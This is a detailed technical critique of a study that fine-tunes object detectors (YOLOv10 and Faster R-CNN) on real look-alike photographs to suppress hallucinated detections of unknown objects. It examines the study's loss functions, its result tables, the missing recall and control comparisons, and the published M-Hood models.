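Suppose a single feature measures how person-like an object looks, from 0 to 10. Pedestrians in the training images score 8 or more, and the background scores 2 or less. Any boundary between 2 and 8 fits this data. If the detector places it halfway, at 5, a horse that scores 6 counts as a pedestrian. Adding look-alikes that score up to 7, labeled as background, moves the halfway point to 7.5, which excludes the horse and anything else that scores below 7.5. Adding unknown objects that score at most 4 instead would move the boundary only to 6, and an ape that scores 7 would still count as a pedestrian.

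A real detector uses hundreds of features, so an object can differ from the background in a way that none of the look-alikes do. The tighter boundary also makes the detector treat a person in a bulky costume who scores 7.2 as background.

### From class names to training images

The procedure has five steps.

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposes categories that resemble each known class in appearance or meaning. One category can serve several classes, since an animal that looks like a cat may also look like a dog.
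2. People check the proposals and discard any category that belongs to a known class. A fire engine resembles a truck, for example, but it also is a truck, so a detector that knows trucks should not learn to ignore it.
3. The researchers take about 2,000 photographs of the remaining categories from Caltech 256, a collection in which a photograph typically shows one main object.
4. They remove every photograph in which the existing labels or the YOLOE detector indicate a known object.
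5. They add the remaining photographs to the detector's original training images, with no object marked in them, and fine-tune the detector on both for 20 epochs. An epoch is one pass through all the images.

The dataset consists of real photographs that the researchers selected and assembled, not computer-generated images, although the paper's abstract calls it "carefully synthesized." The two test sets, Near-OoD and Far-OoD, come from OpenImages, so taking the training photographs from another collection also keeps test images out of the training data.

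With this method, a photograph that is all background needs only an empty list of labels, so nobody has to draw boxes around the look-alikes. A separate "unknown" class would require a box around each one.

Step 4 matters more here than for a test set, because a pedestrian left in a look-alike photograph teaches the detector to ignore pedestrians instead of just distorting a count. Such cases are probably few compared with the correct examples. Even if 100 of the 2,000 photographs still contained a person, the BDD100K training images would provide more than a million labelled objects, assuming that these images are as crowded as the test images. As with the test sets, YOLOE may also mistakenly remove some of the closest look-alikes, which would be among the most useful for training.

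### How the look-alikes enter the training

If 2,000 look-alikes were added to the standard benchmark's training sets, they would make up about 3% of the images for BDD100K and 11% for PASCAL-VOC. The detector processes 64 images at a time, so an average batch would contain about two look-alikes for BDD100K and seven for PASCAL-VOC. The same photographs may therefore affect the PASCAL-VOC detector more, because its original training set is smaller.

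Wu and colleagues otherwise keep YOLOv10's default training settings. In *YOLOv10*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) train the detector from scratch for 500 epochs and gradually lower the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, from 0.01 to 0.0001. Fine-tuning starts again at 0.01, a hundred times the final rate of the original training. That jump can disturb a trained network even without new images. mAP on the known classes falls at first and then largely recovers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the look-alikes cause the fall by giving the detector harder backgrounds, but separating the two causes would require a run on the original images alone at the same learning rate.

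Mosaic augmentation, another default setting, makes it harder for the detector to learn to tell photo collections apart instead of objects, but does not rule this out. Wang and colleagues use it to stitch four training images into one, and switch it off for the last ten epochs. If the fine-tuning keeps this setting, it uses mosaics for its first ten epochs and single images for the other ten. With look-alikes at 3% of the data, the three other images in a look-alike's mosaic are all driving scenes about 92% of the time. The detector must still report the real cars in those scenes, so it cannot succeed by reporting nothing whenever part of the image looks unlike a road. It could still learn to ignore only the part with the unfamiliar style, and the look-alikes appear alone again in the last ten epochs.

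### The loss, and which errors it pushes hardest

A training loss is a number that measures how wrong the detector's outputs are, and training changes the weights to reduce it. Wu and colleagues add a term for the look-alikes to the loss for class scores:

L = L_known + λ · L_look-alike.

L_known is the ordinary class loss on the original images, L_look-alike is the class loss on the look-alike photographs, and λ is the weight on L_look-alike. The paper gives no value of λ for YOLO, but it describes the background labels as the only change to training, which suggests that λ is 1. For Faster R-CNN, it reports that errors on look-alikes count ten times as much as errors on known objects. Anyone repeating the YOLO experiment needs to know λ, because doubling it has roughly the same effect as showing each look-alike twice. The *M-Hood* repository provides the original and fine-tuned YOLOv10 and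 Faster R-CNN models, so others can test them without repeating the training.

To see what the look-alike term does, one has to know which scores the detector should give. For an image with labelled objects, YOLOv10 compares each of its predictions with each true object using the measure

m = s · p^α · IoU^β.

Here s indicates whether the prediction's grid position lies inside the true box, p is the score for the object's class, and IoU is the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. The exponents α and β are 0.5 and 6, so m depends far more on overlap than on score. Predictions with a high m receive a positive target for the correct class. If the largest overlap is 0.9, the prediction with the highest m gets a target of 0.9, and another selected prediction with half that m gets 0.45. All other class scores get a target of 0.

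A photograph of a look-alike contains no labelled object, so the target is 0 for every class at every position. It adds nothing to the box-coordinate losses, which apply only to predictions matched to a labelled object. A photograph of an empty road has the same targets, and the look-alike affects training differently only because the detector starts with higher scores on it.

YOLOv10 builds on YOLOv8, which uses binary cross-entropy for its class scores. If z is the raw score, p the resulting score between 0 and 1, and t the target, then

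p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and loss = −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p).

With a target of 0, the loss is just −ln(1 − p). Its gradient shows how strongly training pushes the raw score down. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives

gradient = p.

The push on a wrong score is therefore equal to the score itself.

| Score p on a look-alike | Loss | Gradient on the raw score |
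|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.78 | 1.51 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A score of 0.78 has about five times the loss of a score of 0.25 and is pushed down about three times as hard. Wu and colleagues show test photographs in which scores fall by about this much. In one with sheep, the original detector reports several objects with confidences of up to 0.78. After four epochs, most of the boxes are gone, and the rest have confidences of 0.2 to 0.3. The sheep photograph is not in the training data, so its scores fall only because the detector has changed its response to similar features.

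A hallucination disappears once its score drops below the confidence threshold of 0.25, so the score does not have to reach 0. For a box at 0.78, the raw score has to fall from about 1.27 to below −1.10. A detector with a lower threshold would still report some of the boxes whose scores were reduced.

Training pushes high-scoring detections down more strongly, which also makes labelling errors more harmful. If a clearly visible person remains in a look-alike photograph and the detector gives that person a score of 0.95, training suppresses this correct detection more strongly than it suppresses most hallucinations. Inspecting the look-alike photographs with the highest-scoring detections before training would therefore do the most good.

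### Objectness without an objectness output

Wu and colleagues describe their method as lowering the *objectness* of unknown objects, so that the detector discards them before it chooses a class. However, YOLOv10 has no separate output for objectness. The part of the network that makes the predictions has one branch for class scores and one for box coordinates. Wang and colleagues list loss weights of 0.5 for the class scores and 7.5 and 1.5 for two losses on the boxes, but none for objectness.

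YOLOv10 has no separate objectness score, so the highest class score determines both whether the model reports a box and which label it assigns. Early YOLO versions multiplied a separate objectness score by each class score, so lowering the objectness score suppressed every label at once.

Suppose a horse gets 0.78 for "pedestrian", 0.10 for "rider" and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. The gradient for each class equals its score, so training mostly lowers the "pedestrian" score. The detector learns that this shape is not a pedestrian, which is narrower than learning that it is not an object of interest. A class gets almost no direct training if no look-alike scores high for it. If none of the photographs trigger "traffic sign", for example, the detector may continue to mistake billboards for signs.

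Some protection can still spread between classes, because the class scores depend on shared features from earlier layers, and the default training settings update those layers too. Counting hallucinations separately for each predicted class would help show how far the protection spreads.

### Older methods that work in a similar way

Training a model on examples it should reject is an established idea. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained anomaly detectors for text and images with an added dataset of outliers, and found that this helped them recognise anomalies they had not seen in training. They also found that image-generating models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, may assign a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and they used outlier exposure to reduce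 this problem.

The loss in outlier exposure has the same form, with one term for normal data and a weighted term for outliers, but the target for outliers is different. A softmax classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so the outlier term trains it to spread them evenly. With ten classes, the ideal output for an outlier is 0.1 for each, and a filter must then recognise this flat pattern. A detector such as YOLOv10 can instead give every class a score near 0, so its ordinary confidence threshold removes the box without a filter.

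*Hard-negative mining*, a long-standing practice in object detection, is even more similar to this method. Researchers run a detector on images that do not contain the objects it should find, train it to treat its false detections as background, and repeat the process as often as they like. Wu and colleagues instead choose look-alikes by category, without first checking whether each photograph fools the detector. Many probably do not. The original BDD100K detector makes only 701 detections on the roughly 1,000 images of Near-OoD, so it reports nothing on at least about 300 of them. If it responds similarly to the 2,000 look-alikes, a substantial share of them will change the detector little at the start of training, because the gradient is small where the scores are already low.

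Choosing by category, though, produces a set that can serve several detectors with the same class list, whereas mined errors are specific to one version of one detector. One could also combine the two approaches by collecting more photographs of the proposed categories and keeping those that produce confident errors.

People who train YOLO detectors also commonly add background images, which contain no known object, to reduce false detections. If λ is 1, the look-alike training is technically the same, because in both cases the detector is trained with its usual loss on extra images with empty label lists.

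Wu and colleagues use real photographs selected for their resemblance to the known classes to train the detector to suppress unknown objects in general, including those that resemble no known class. This choice of images and this aim are new. They call their approach a new "paradigm", which is too strong a word for the training step itself. Earlier work had also used outliers to train a detector. VOS does this with artificial feature vectors, although it still relies on a filter to reject the boxes.

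That claim needs a comparison with ordinary background images. Wu and colleagues compare closer look-alike categories with more distant ones, but they do not test a detector fine-tuned on 2,000 photographs of, say, empty fields and walls. That test would show how much of the benefit comes from resemblance and how much from adding any background images.

### Is it like adversarial training?

Wu and colleagues compare their method to adversarial training, which protects a network against inputs that someone has altered to deceive it. For each training image x with correct label y, adversarial training looks for the small change δ that does the most damage, and then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

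min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ].

The limit ε keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice. SAFE makes a similar change to its training images but uses the result to train a filter.

The comparison works as a description of where the method belongs, because networks can be protected against both altered images and unknown objects either during training or by checks at run time. Wu and colleagues also make clear that one kind of training addresses tiny malicious alterations, while the other addresses objects outside the class list.

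The comparison with adversarial training is a misleading explanation of how the method works. Adversarial training keeps the original label, so a pedestrian with a few altered pixels is still labelled a pedestrian. This enlarges the region around known objects in which the network gives the correct class. Look-alike training instead labels objects near a known class as background, which shrinks the region assigned to that class. In the example with one feature, it moved the boundary from 5 to 7.5, towards the real pedestrians. A detector could therefore become better at rejecting horses but also more likely to miss a pedestrian after a small change to the image.

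Adversarial training also searches for new damaging changes as the network's weights change, whereas the look-alike photographs stay the same for all 20 epochs. Once the detector gives these photographs low scores, they have little further effect on training, and the procedure doesn't search for objects that still deceive it. This matters because Wu and colleagues mention attackers as a reason for their work, noting that someone could cause a false detection with an unaltered unknown object. An attacker could try many objects against the fine-tuned detector and keep the one that works. Repeated hard-negative mining would come closer to a defence, since each round would look for remaining errors and add them to the training data. Even then, there would be no equivalent of ε, because no agreed measure of similarity defines which unknown objects the detector should be able to reject.

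## How much does the training help one-stage detectors?

Wu and colleagues took two YOLOv10 detectors, one trained on BDD100K and one on PASCAL-VOC, and fine-tuned each on look-alikes for 20 epochs. They then counted hallucinations on Near-OoD and Far-OoD at the default confidence threshold of 0.25. The test sets contain none of the look-alike categories used in fine-tuning, so the detectors can improve only if the fine-tuning generalizes to other kinds of unknown object.

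The table gives the number of detections left on each test set of about 1,000 images. It lists the two versions of the study separately because their test images differ. KNN is the nearest-neighbour filter described earlier.

| Detector and version | Test set | Original | Original + KNN | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned + KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, extended | Near-OoD | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
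| BDD100K, extended | Far-OoD | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| BDD100K, conference | Near-OoD | 708 | 297 | 145 | 78 |
| BDD100K, conference | Far-OoD | 641 | 290 | 136 | 83 |
| PASCAL-VOC, conference | Near-OoD | 991 | 424 | 364 | 195 |
| PASCAL-VOC, conference | Far-OoD | 431 | 176 | 140 | 87 |

In the extended version, training alone removes 81% of the driving detector's hallucinations on Near-OoD and 87% on Far-OoD, compared with 48% and 44% for the filter alone. The training also does not increase the running time, because it changes only the network's weights.

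Combining fine-tuning with the filter removes more hallucinations than either does alone, although fine-tuning leaves fewer for the filter to remove. On Near-OoD, the filter accepts 52% of the original detector's hallucinations and 60% of the fine-tuned detector's. Its FPR95 is therefore worse after fine-tuning, even though the number of hallucinations that pass it falls from 363 to 80.

The PASCAL-VOC detector improves less. In the conference version, training alone removes 63% of its hallucinations on Near-OoD and 68% on Far-OoD. In the extended version, Wu and colleagues report reductions of 85.8% and 86.4%, but these include the filter. The percentages in their filter comparison correspond to whole numbers of boxes if the fine-tuned detector made 326 detections on Near-OoD and 131 on Far-OoD, in which case training alone would have removed about 65% and 70%.

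This order is surprising, because look-alikes make up a larger share of the training images for PASCAL-VOC than for BDD100K. One possible reason is that PASCAL-VOC consists of everyday photographs, much like the look-alikes and the test images, so its detector can't lower its scores for everyday photographs without losing real objects, whereas a driving detector can. Another is that PASCAL-VOC has more animal classes, which may make its unknown animals harder to reject. The counts alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

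### Why one paper reports 88% and the other 91%

Both figures are for the BDD100K detector with the filter and combine the Near-OoD and Far-OoD counts. He and colleagues cut hallucinations by 88%, from 1,349 to 161. In the extended version, hallucinations fell by 91%, from 1,367 to 127.

Training alone accounts for 84% in the extended version and 79% in the conference version. The extended version's abstract is therefore misleading when it presents the 91% as the effect of a training method that works independently of any filter.

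Nearly all of the difference between 88% and 91% comes from Far-OoD, where the combined reduction rose from 87.1% to 92.9%. On Near-OoD, it fell from 89.0% to 88.6%. The researchers had changed how they assembled the test images and how they checked the look-alikes for known objects, so the 91% figure is not good evidence that the method had improved.

The combined counts also seem to use the more favourable of two filter thresholds. For the KNN filter on the fine-tuned driving detector, Wu and colleagues report an FPR95 on Near-OoD of 69.92% when the threshold is set on all known-class detections, and 60.15% when atypical known objects are removed first. The table's count of 80 hallucinations is 60.15% of 133, while the first threshold would leave 93. On Far-OoD, the published count of 47 also matches the second threshold, and the first would leave 57.

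Correcting the threshold to the ordinary one lowers the combined reduction slightly, from 91% to 89%, and the conference paper's figure from 88% to 87%.

### What happens to accuracy on known objects

The driving detector's mAP falls from 26.28 to 25.56 out of 100, a loss of 0.72 points, or just under 3% of its original value. In the conference version, He and colleagues describe the loss as one percentage point. The hallucination counts fall sharply in the first epoch of fine-tuning and level off within several more.

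An average over all objects could hide a larger loss among the hard ones. Wu and colleagues report separate figures for small and partly hidden objects, but only for smaller experiments in which they fine-tuned on a selected subset of the driving images. The changes below are from the experiment closest to the main one.

| Known objects | mAP before | mAP after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
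| All | 26.28 | 25.06 | 5% |
| Small | 2.78 | 2.59 | 7% |
| Partly hidden | 6.61 | 6.49 | 2% |

The researchers call the results on hard objects comparable, and the absolute difference is small. But the original detector was already so poor on small objects that it had little accuracy to lose, and the relative loss there is somewhat larger than the average. This would be worrying because distant pedestrians are small objects, but without repeated runs, a change of 0.19 points could also be chance.

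Anyone who downloads the published models should measure mAP again. The *M-Hood* page lists 0.34 for the fine-tuned driving detector, while the extended version of the paper gives 0.2556, and the page does not explain the difference. Its hallucination counts come from the conference version. The fine-tuned PASCAL-VOC file is about 50% larger than the original (94 MB against 63 MB). Extra training data saved in the file could explain this, but it is sensible to check that both files contain a network of the same size before comparing them.

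### Correcting one kind of mistake after deployment

If a company discovers that its detector labels horses as pedestrians, it could collect photographs of horses and fine-tune the detector directly on them. Wu and colleagues call this the *few-shot* setting because it uses a small number of examples from the category that causes the errors.

Researchers tested the training on images of horses, monkeys and cattle, using a detector trained on BDD100K. For each animal, they collected about 1,000 images from OpenImages that contained no known object, fine-tuned the detector on 100 of them and tested it on the rest. On the horse images, false pedestrian detections fell from over 1,000 to roughly 300. False detections fell by more than 70% for all three animals, and results on the test images stopped improving after about 15 epochs.

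A second experiment varied the number of training images from 0 to 256 and tested each version on 1,500 other images of horses. With 64 training images, hallucinations fell by more than 60%, and with 200, they fell by more than 80%. Adding more images helped little. Most of the hallucinations were false pedestrians, and these also fell the most.

This is probably the most practical result in the study, because two hundred photographs are easy to collect and the fault was serious. The original detector produced more than one false pedestrian detection per horse image. An 80% reduction is useful even if it does not extend to any other animal.

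Still, even after training on horses, the detector produced 300 false pedestrian detections on about 900 images, or roughly one for every three. False detections on the 100 training images approached zero, so the detector had nearly fit its examples without learning to reject horses in general. The training and test images also come from the same collection, which makes the test easier than one using images of horses from a car's camera.

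Two missing measurements would show how useful the few-shot training is. One is mAP on known objects after that training, which Wu and colleagues do not report. The other is the number of false pedestrians that the detector produces on the same horse images after general fine-tuning. If that number is already near 300, the few-shot training adds little, but if it is still near 1,000, general fine-tuning has failed on one of the most obvious cases it was meant to cover.

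### Do the falling confidences explain the result?

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower counts. The first is that fine-tuning lowers the detector's confidence. During fine-tuning, average confidence on the Near-OoD test set fell from 0.46 to 0.29, while detections fell from roughly 700 to 200. On the Far-OoD test set, detections fell from about 640 to 170. They conclude that suppressing confidence directly helps reduce hallucinations.

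This is true almost by definition, since a reported box normally disappears only when its confidence falls below the threshold. The average of 0.29 does imply that most of the surviving hallucinations lie just above the threshold. But explaining the improvement would require the same curve for real cars and pedestrians. If their confidence stayed level while that of unknown objects fell, the training would have taught the detector to distinguish between them.

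### Do the heat maps explain it?

The second explanation comes from saliency maps, which are heat maps of the network's activity. For each detected object, Wu and colleagues took the features inside the predicted box from several layers and averaged them into a single map. They used the PASCAL-VOC detector because objects in BDD100K are often too small for a readable map.

On photographs of known objects, the original detector's maps are brightest on the object's body and sometimes on its surroundings. On unknown objects, they are often brightest on edges, corners or background texture. Many false "bird" detections occur in front of green trees, and there the maps are brightest on the leaves. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned something like "bird features *or* typical bird surroundings", so foliage alone was enough to trigger the label.

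After fine-tuning, the maps for known objects show less activity in the background and more on the object. The researchers infer that training on look-alikes made the detector less likely to identify an object from context alone. This is plausible, because training on a photograph of an unlisted animal among trees, with no object marked, should weaken the detector's association between trees and birds.

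The maps are weak evidence for this. They show where the features are strong, but later parts of the network may give little weight to a strong feature and a lot to a faint one. The comparison before and after training also uses known objects rather than hallucinations, because most hallucinations disappear after training. A more direct test would be to paint over the leaves and the object separately in a photograph with a false "bird", and record how far the score falls each time.

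This explanation is also somewhat at odds with the method. If hallucinations come mainly from the background, photographs of trees without animals should work about as well as photographs of look-alikes, and the careful choice of similar categories would matter less. It is quite possible that context causes the false birds in the trees, while resemblance causes detectors to label horses as pedestrians.

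### Which hallucinations remain?

Wu and colleagues sort the errors that survive both the training and the filter into three types, using examples from the PASCAL-VOC detector.

- *Close resemblance.* The detector labels a white tiger cub as a cat and a narrow bench as a chair.
- *Misleading surroundings.* It labels a monkey sitting on green grass as a bird, and an offshore drilling platform as a boat. The platform also has some of the structure of a ship.
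- *Similar outline.* It labels a plant with a bird-like posture as a bird, and a sculpture of a bear wearing clothes as a person.

The first type of error may be impossible to remove entirely. A boundary tight enough to exclude a tiger cub could also exclude some real cats, and for many uses, calling a tiger cub a cat is fairly harmless. The bear sculpture is more worrying, because similar errors would make a car brake needlessly for statues, and a car that has learned to ignore human outlines is dangerous.

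The second type is the most informative about the training. The saliency maps were supposed to show errors like the monkey on the grass disappearing, but this one remains, so the training has at best weakened the detector's reliance on context. The study does not report how many errors there were of each type. Those counts would be useful because more photographs of look-alikes might reduce errors caused by outlines, while errors caused by context call for more varied backgrounds. The study also gives no such examples for the driving detector, whose remaining mistakes matter more.

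### Would lower scores for everything give the same result?

The most serious gap in the evidence is that it doesn't rule out a drop in scores for all objects, both known and unknown, after fine-tuning. A fixed threshold of 0.25 would then remove hallucinations, but it would also remove correct detections of pedestrians.

An example shows why mAP would not reveal this. A detector might give four real pedestrians confidences of 0.90, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.35, and three unknown objects 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. At a threshold of 0.25, it reports all seven. If every score is halved, only two pedestrians, now at 0.45 and 0.35, and one unknown object, now at 0.30, remain above the threshold. Hallucinations fall by two thirds, but the detector misses half of the pedestrians.

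mAP stays the same. It depends on the order of the detections, which halving does not change, and its calculation normally includes detections far below the threshold used on the road. The whole effect would be available without any training, by raising the original detector's threshold from 0.25 to 0.50.

The published confidence figures fit such a general drop. Suppose the original detector's 700 hallucinations on Near-OoD have confidences spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.67, which gives the reported average of 0.46. Lowering every raw score by 1.3 would leave 200 of them above the threshold, with an average confidence of about 0.30. Wu and colleagues report about 200 hallucinations with an average confidence of 0.29. The same change would also remove every detection of a real object that had a confidence below 0.55.

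The calculation assumes that the original scores were evenly spread, which may not be true. If more of them were very high, a general drop would leave an average above 0.29, and the reported value would suggest that training lowered the most confident hallucinations more than the rest. The calculation shows only that a general drop could explain the published figures.

A drop of this size is unlikely for clearly visible objects in driving scenes, because the detector continues to train on the original images, whose labels raise the scores of known objects. For the class loss described earlier, the gradient on a known object is its score minus its target. If a pedestrian's score fell from 0.80 to 0.52 while its target was 0.80, a gradient of magnitude 0.28 would push it back up. A batch of 64 images contains many such pedestrians and about two look-alikes. Small or half-hidden pedestrians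 are less protected, because their scores are already low and they may resemble what the detector now treats as background.

This correction applies only to driving scenes, so the detector could still have learned to make fewer detections in everyday photographs. Part of the improvement would then disappear if the horse stood on a road.

### How to compare the detectors fairly

*Recall* is the share of known objects that the detector reports at its threshold. A fair comparison would hold it constant.

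1. Run the original detector on the BDD100K test images at a threshold of 0.25 and record its recall.
2. Run the fine-tuned detector on the same images and adjust its threshold until it reaches the same recall.
3. Count the hallucinations that each detector produces at its own threshold.

If the fine-tuned detector reached the original recall at a threshold of 0.24, its count would stay close to 133 and the 81% reduction would hold. If it needed a threshold of 0.12, the count might be several times as high. A better comparison would cover several levels of recall and test small and partly hidden objects separately.

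Wu and colleagues do not report how the training affects YOLOv10's recall, although they measured precision and recall for a change to Faster R-CNN. This makes training harder to compare with filtering. The filter's threshold keeps about 95% of known detections, so it loses about 5%. The training removes far more hallucinations than the filter does, but nobody has measured how much recall it loses.

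Anyone who has the driving images can run this test on the M-Hood models, and *Drive-SynOOD-OD* would be a good image set for it. An image generator inserted wild boar, deer, dogs, strollers and scooters into BDD100K validation images, and the original labels were kept. Known and unknown objects therefore appear in the same scene from the same camera, so a detector cannot score well by recognising everyday photographs. The inserted objects may show traces of editing, so photographs of real animals on real roads would be better. No results for the M-Hood models on this set appear to be public.

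### One run and a checkpoint chosen on the test images

He and colleagues tracked mAP and the hallucination counts on Near-OoD and Far-OoD throughout fine-tuning, then selected a version that "strikes a balance" between mAP and hallucinations. They therefore chose the model partly by its results on the same test sets they later used to evaluate it.

A rough estimate suggests that choosing the best checkpoint affects the result only slightly. The count of 133 hallucinations on Near-OoD has a chance variation of about 12 if the boxes are independent. Choosing the best of some fifteen similar epochs might lower the count by about 20. An unselected model would then have around 153 hallucinations, and the reduction would be 78% instead of 81%. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of unknown objects would remove this doubt.

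The study reports no repeated training runs, so it doesn't directly measure how much the results vary, and some of its figures are inconsistent. In the main results, the original driving detector makes 701 detections on Near-OoD and 666 on Far-OoD. In a later table, a detector with the same mAP makes 770 and 574. In the confidence analysis, the counts fall from about 700 and 640 to about 200 and 170, well above the final 133 and 85 in the main results. Different versions of the test images or different checkpoints may explain these differences. Gaps of 10 to 15% between tables are therefore not good evidence of a training effect, but the fall from 701 to 133 is much too large to be explained by such inconsistencies.

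There is also no control run on the original images alone, although the extra epochs might themselves change how the detector responds to unknown objects. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) gives some reason to check this. It studies what happens to objects outside the class list when researchers fine-tune a broad-vocabulary detector for a narrower task. The common explanation is that training teaches the detector to treat these objects as background, because they appear in the training images without labels.

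To test that explanation, the experimenters exempted unlabelled regions from the objectness loss if the earlier, broader detector had scored them as likely objects. These regions made up less than 0.4% of all candidates but had produced 37 to 67% of the downward push on objectness. The experiment covered two kinds of detector and two kinds of image, with five runs per condition, and ruled out the usual form of the explanation for the part of the network where the losses were greatest. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a detector's response to unlisted objects in some way other than by labelling them as background.

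That study began with detectors that had learned many classes, whereas the YOLOv10 detectors already had short class lists, so extra training on the same classes may change them much less. A control run would show how much of the 81% is due to the look-alikes, and it takes only 20 epochs on one graphics processor. Until someone does one, the 81% measures only the effect of the whole procedure.

### Has anyone else obtained the result?

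As of November 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the YOLOv10 experiment. Lee and colleagues cite the work for its audit of the unknown-only images but do not test the training.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) is closer in method. It fine-tunes two transformer detectors, DINO-DETR and Grounding DINO, on street scenes with artificially added unknown objects, but it puts those objects in an additional class, so the detector learns to report them as unknown. A good result would show that training on examples of unknown objects helps, which is a weaker claim than Wu and colleagues make. It wouldn't show that a detector taught to ignore some unknown objects will ignore others.

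All the YOLO results in the study also come from YOLOv10. A later version with the same kind of class scores and no separate objectness output would probably respond similarly, because the downward push on the scores comes from the class loss rather than from anything specific to YOLOv10. The effect could still be much larger or smaller in a network with different features or default training settings.

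## Does it work in two-stage and transformer detectors?

YOLOv10 discards a box when its class scores all fall below the confidence threshold, so training that lowers these scores on unknown objects can remove the false detections. Faster R-CNN has an objectness score and a background score, which should make unknown objects easier to suppress, but the standard software doesn't use either score to reject a box.

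The region proposal network uses its objectness scores only to rank regions. The *M-Hood* models use the implementation in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn*, which by default passes up to 1,000 proposals per image to the second stage, with a minimum objectness score of 0. If training lowers a horse's objectness from 0.9 to 0.3 and the grass around it scores 0.01, the horse still ranks near the top and reaches the second stage.

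Debian's copy of *roi_heads.py*, the PyTorch code for the second stage, drops the background probability and turns every class score above the threshold into a separate detection. It removes overlapping boxes only if they have the same class. A horse that scores 0.40 for "pedestrian" and 0.30 for "rider" can therefore count as two hallucinations.

### Using the background score

Wu and colleagues add a rule that discards a proposal if its highest score is for background. Suppose two proposals both score 0.40 for "pedestrian". The first scores 0.50 for background, and the second scores 0.10 for background and 0.45 for "rider". The standard software reports a pedestrian in both cases, but the new rule discards the first proposal.

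The rule can't remove a detection with a confidence above 0.5, because that leaves less than 0.5 for the background. It therefore helps only with lower-confidence hallucinations, and would keep a horse labelled "pedestrian" at 0.8.

Wu and colleagues measured the rule's effect on known-class images, before any fine-tuning.

| | PASCAL-VOC, without rule | PASCAL-VOC, with rule | BDD100K, without rule | BDD100K, with rule |
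|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 54.44% | 69.50% | 61.30% | 76.17% |
| Recall | 69.68% | 64.62% | 71.55% | 63.89% |
| mAP | 40.2 | 39.1 | 26.4 | 25.2 |

These figures imply that the rule removes 51% of false detections on PASCAL-VOC and 56% on BDD100K. It also removes 7% and 11% of correct detections, respectively, which is more than the roughly 5% of known detections that a filter rejects at the usual setting.

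Wu and colleagues describe the loss as a few correct detections. By the same arithmetic, about one in seven of the boxes the rule removes on PASCAL-VOC is correct, and nearly one in four on BDD100K. The removed boxes all have confidences below 0.5, so they come late in the ranking, where precision is already low and each correct detection adds little to the average. As a result, mAP falls by only about one point.

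In driving images, the rule mostly removes boxes on objects that are small, partly hidden, badly lit or near the edge of the image, such as a partly hidden car in the distance. The lower recall shows how often the background probability exceeds that of the correct class, as Dhamija and colleagues warned.

A higher confidence threshold would also raise precision and lower recall. Comparing the rule with a higher threshold at the same recall would show whether the background score adds useful information, but Wu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

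### Fine-tuning the later layers

For Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues fine-tune only the region proposal network and the second stage during the 20 epochs. They freeze the backbone and the *feature pyramid*, which combines backbone features at several resolutions so the detector can find both small and large objects. Freezing them preserves the features the detector has learned for known objects. But if those features barely distinguish a horse from a rider, the later layers have little information for telling them apart.

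Errors on look-alikes are weighted ten times as heavily as errors on known objects, possibly because most of a look-alike photograph is easy background. By default, PyTorch trains the second stage on up to 512 proposals per image. In a photograph of a deer, all of them should be labelled "background", but many show only grass or sky, which the detector already rejects. The larger weight gives the few proposals on the deer more influence.

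A separate background output helps here. Suppose a detector gives a horse raw scores of 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for background and 0 for "rider", and ignore the other classes. The probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training raises the background's raw score to 3, they become 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. This one change lowers the probabilities of both classes, whereas YOLOv10 has to lower each class score separately.

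In this example, the "pedestrian" score is still just above the confidence threshold of 0.25, so only the new rule removes the box. The example code on the M-Hood page runs the standard PyTorch detector without this rule, so anyone who uses M-Hood's Faster R-CNN models should add it. To reproduce the published counts, users also need to raise the confidence threshold from PyTorch's default of 0.05 to 0.25.

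### Results for Faster R-CNN

The table shows the number of detections left on each test set.

| Known classes | Test set | Original | Original + KNN | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned + KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Near-OoD | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| BDD100K | Far-OoD | 1,634 | 813 | 242 | 167 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Near-OoD | 2,150 | 1,332 | 1,201 | 710 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Far-OoD | 1,335 | 501 | 596 | 253 |

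On BDD100K, fine-tuning removes about 85% of the hallucinations on both test sets. On PASCAL-VOC, it removes 44% on Near-OoD and 55% on Far-OoD. On Far-OoD, the KNN filter alone does better than fine-tuning alone, leaving 501 hallucinations instead of 596. In every other comparison across the three detectors, fine-tuning alone beats the filter alone.

The M-Hood page gives slightly different counts for BDD100K with Near-OoD: 2,595 for the original detector, 395 after fine-tuning and 270 after adding the filter. The first two nearly match the paper, but the last is well above the paper's 207. Someone may have swapped two digits, or the counts may come from different runs. With 270, the filter would accept 68% of the fine-tuned detector's hallucinations on Near-OoD, compared with 53% if the count is 207. The filter accepts 69% on Far-OoD, which makes 270 slightly more plausible. The total reduction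 would then be about 90% instead of 92%.

The M-Hood page also lists an mAP of 0.252 for the fine-tuned BDD100K detector, the same value Wu and colleagues give for the original detector with the background rule. Either fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy further, or the page repeats the original detector's figure.

### Did the original detector already use the rule?

Wu and colleagues do not say whether the counts for the original Faster R-CNN include the background rule. They introduce the rule before the fine-tuning and say the comparison used the same conditions as for YOLO, which suggests that both the original and fine-tuned detectors used the rule. If only the fine-tuned detector used it, part of the improvement comes from the rule rather than the look-alikes.

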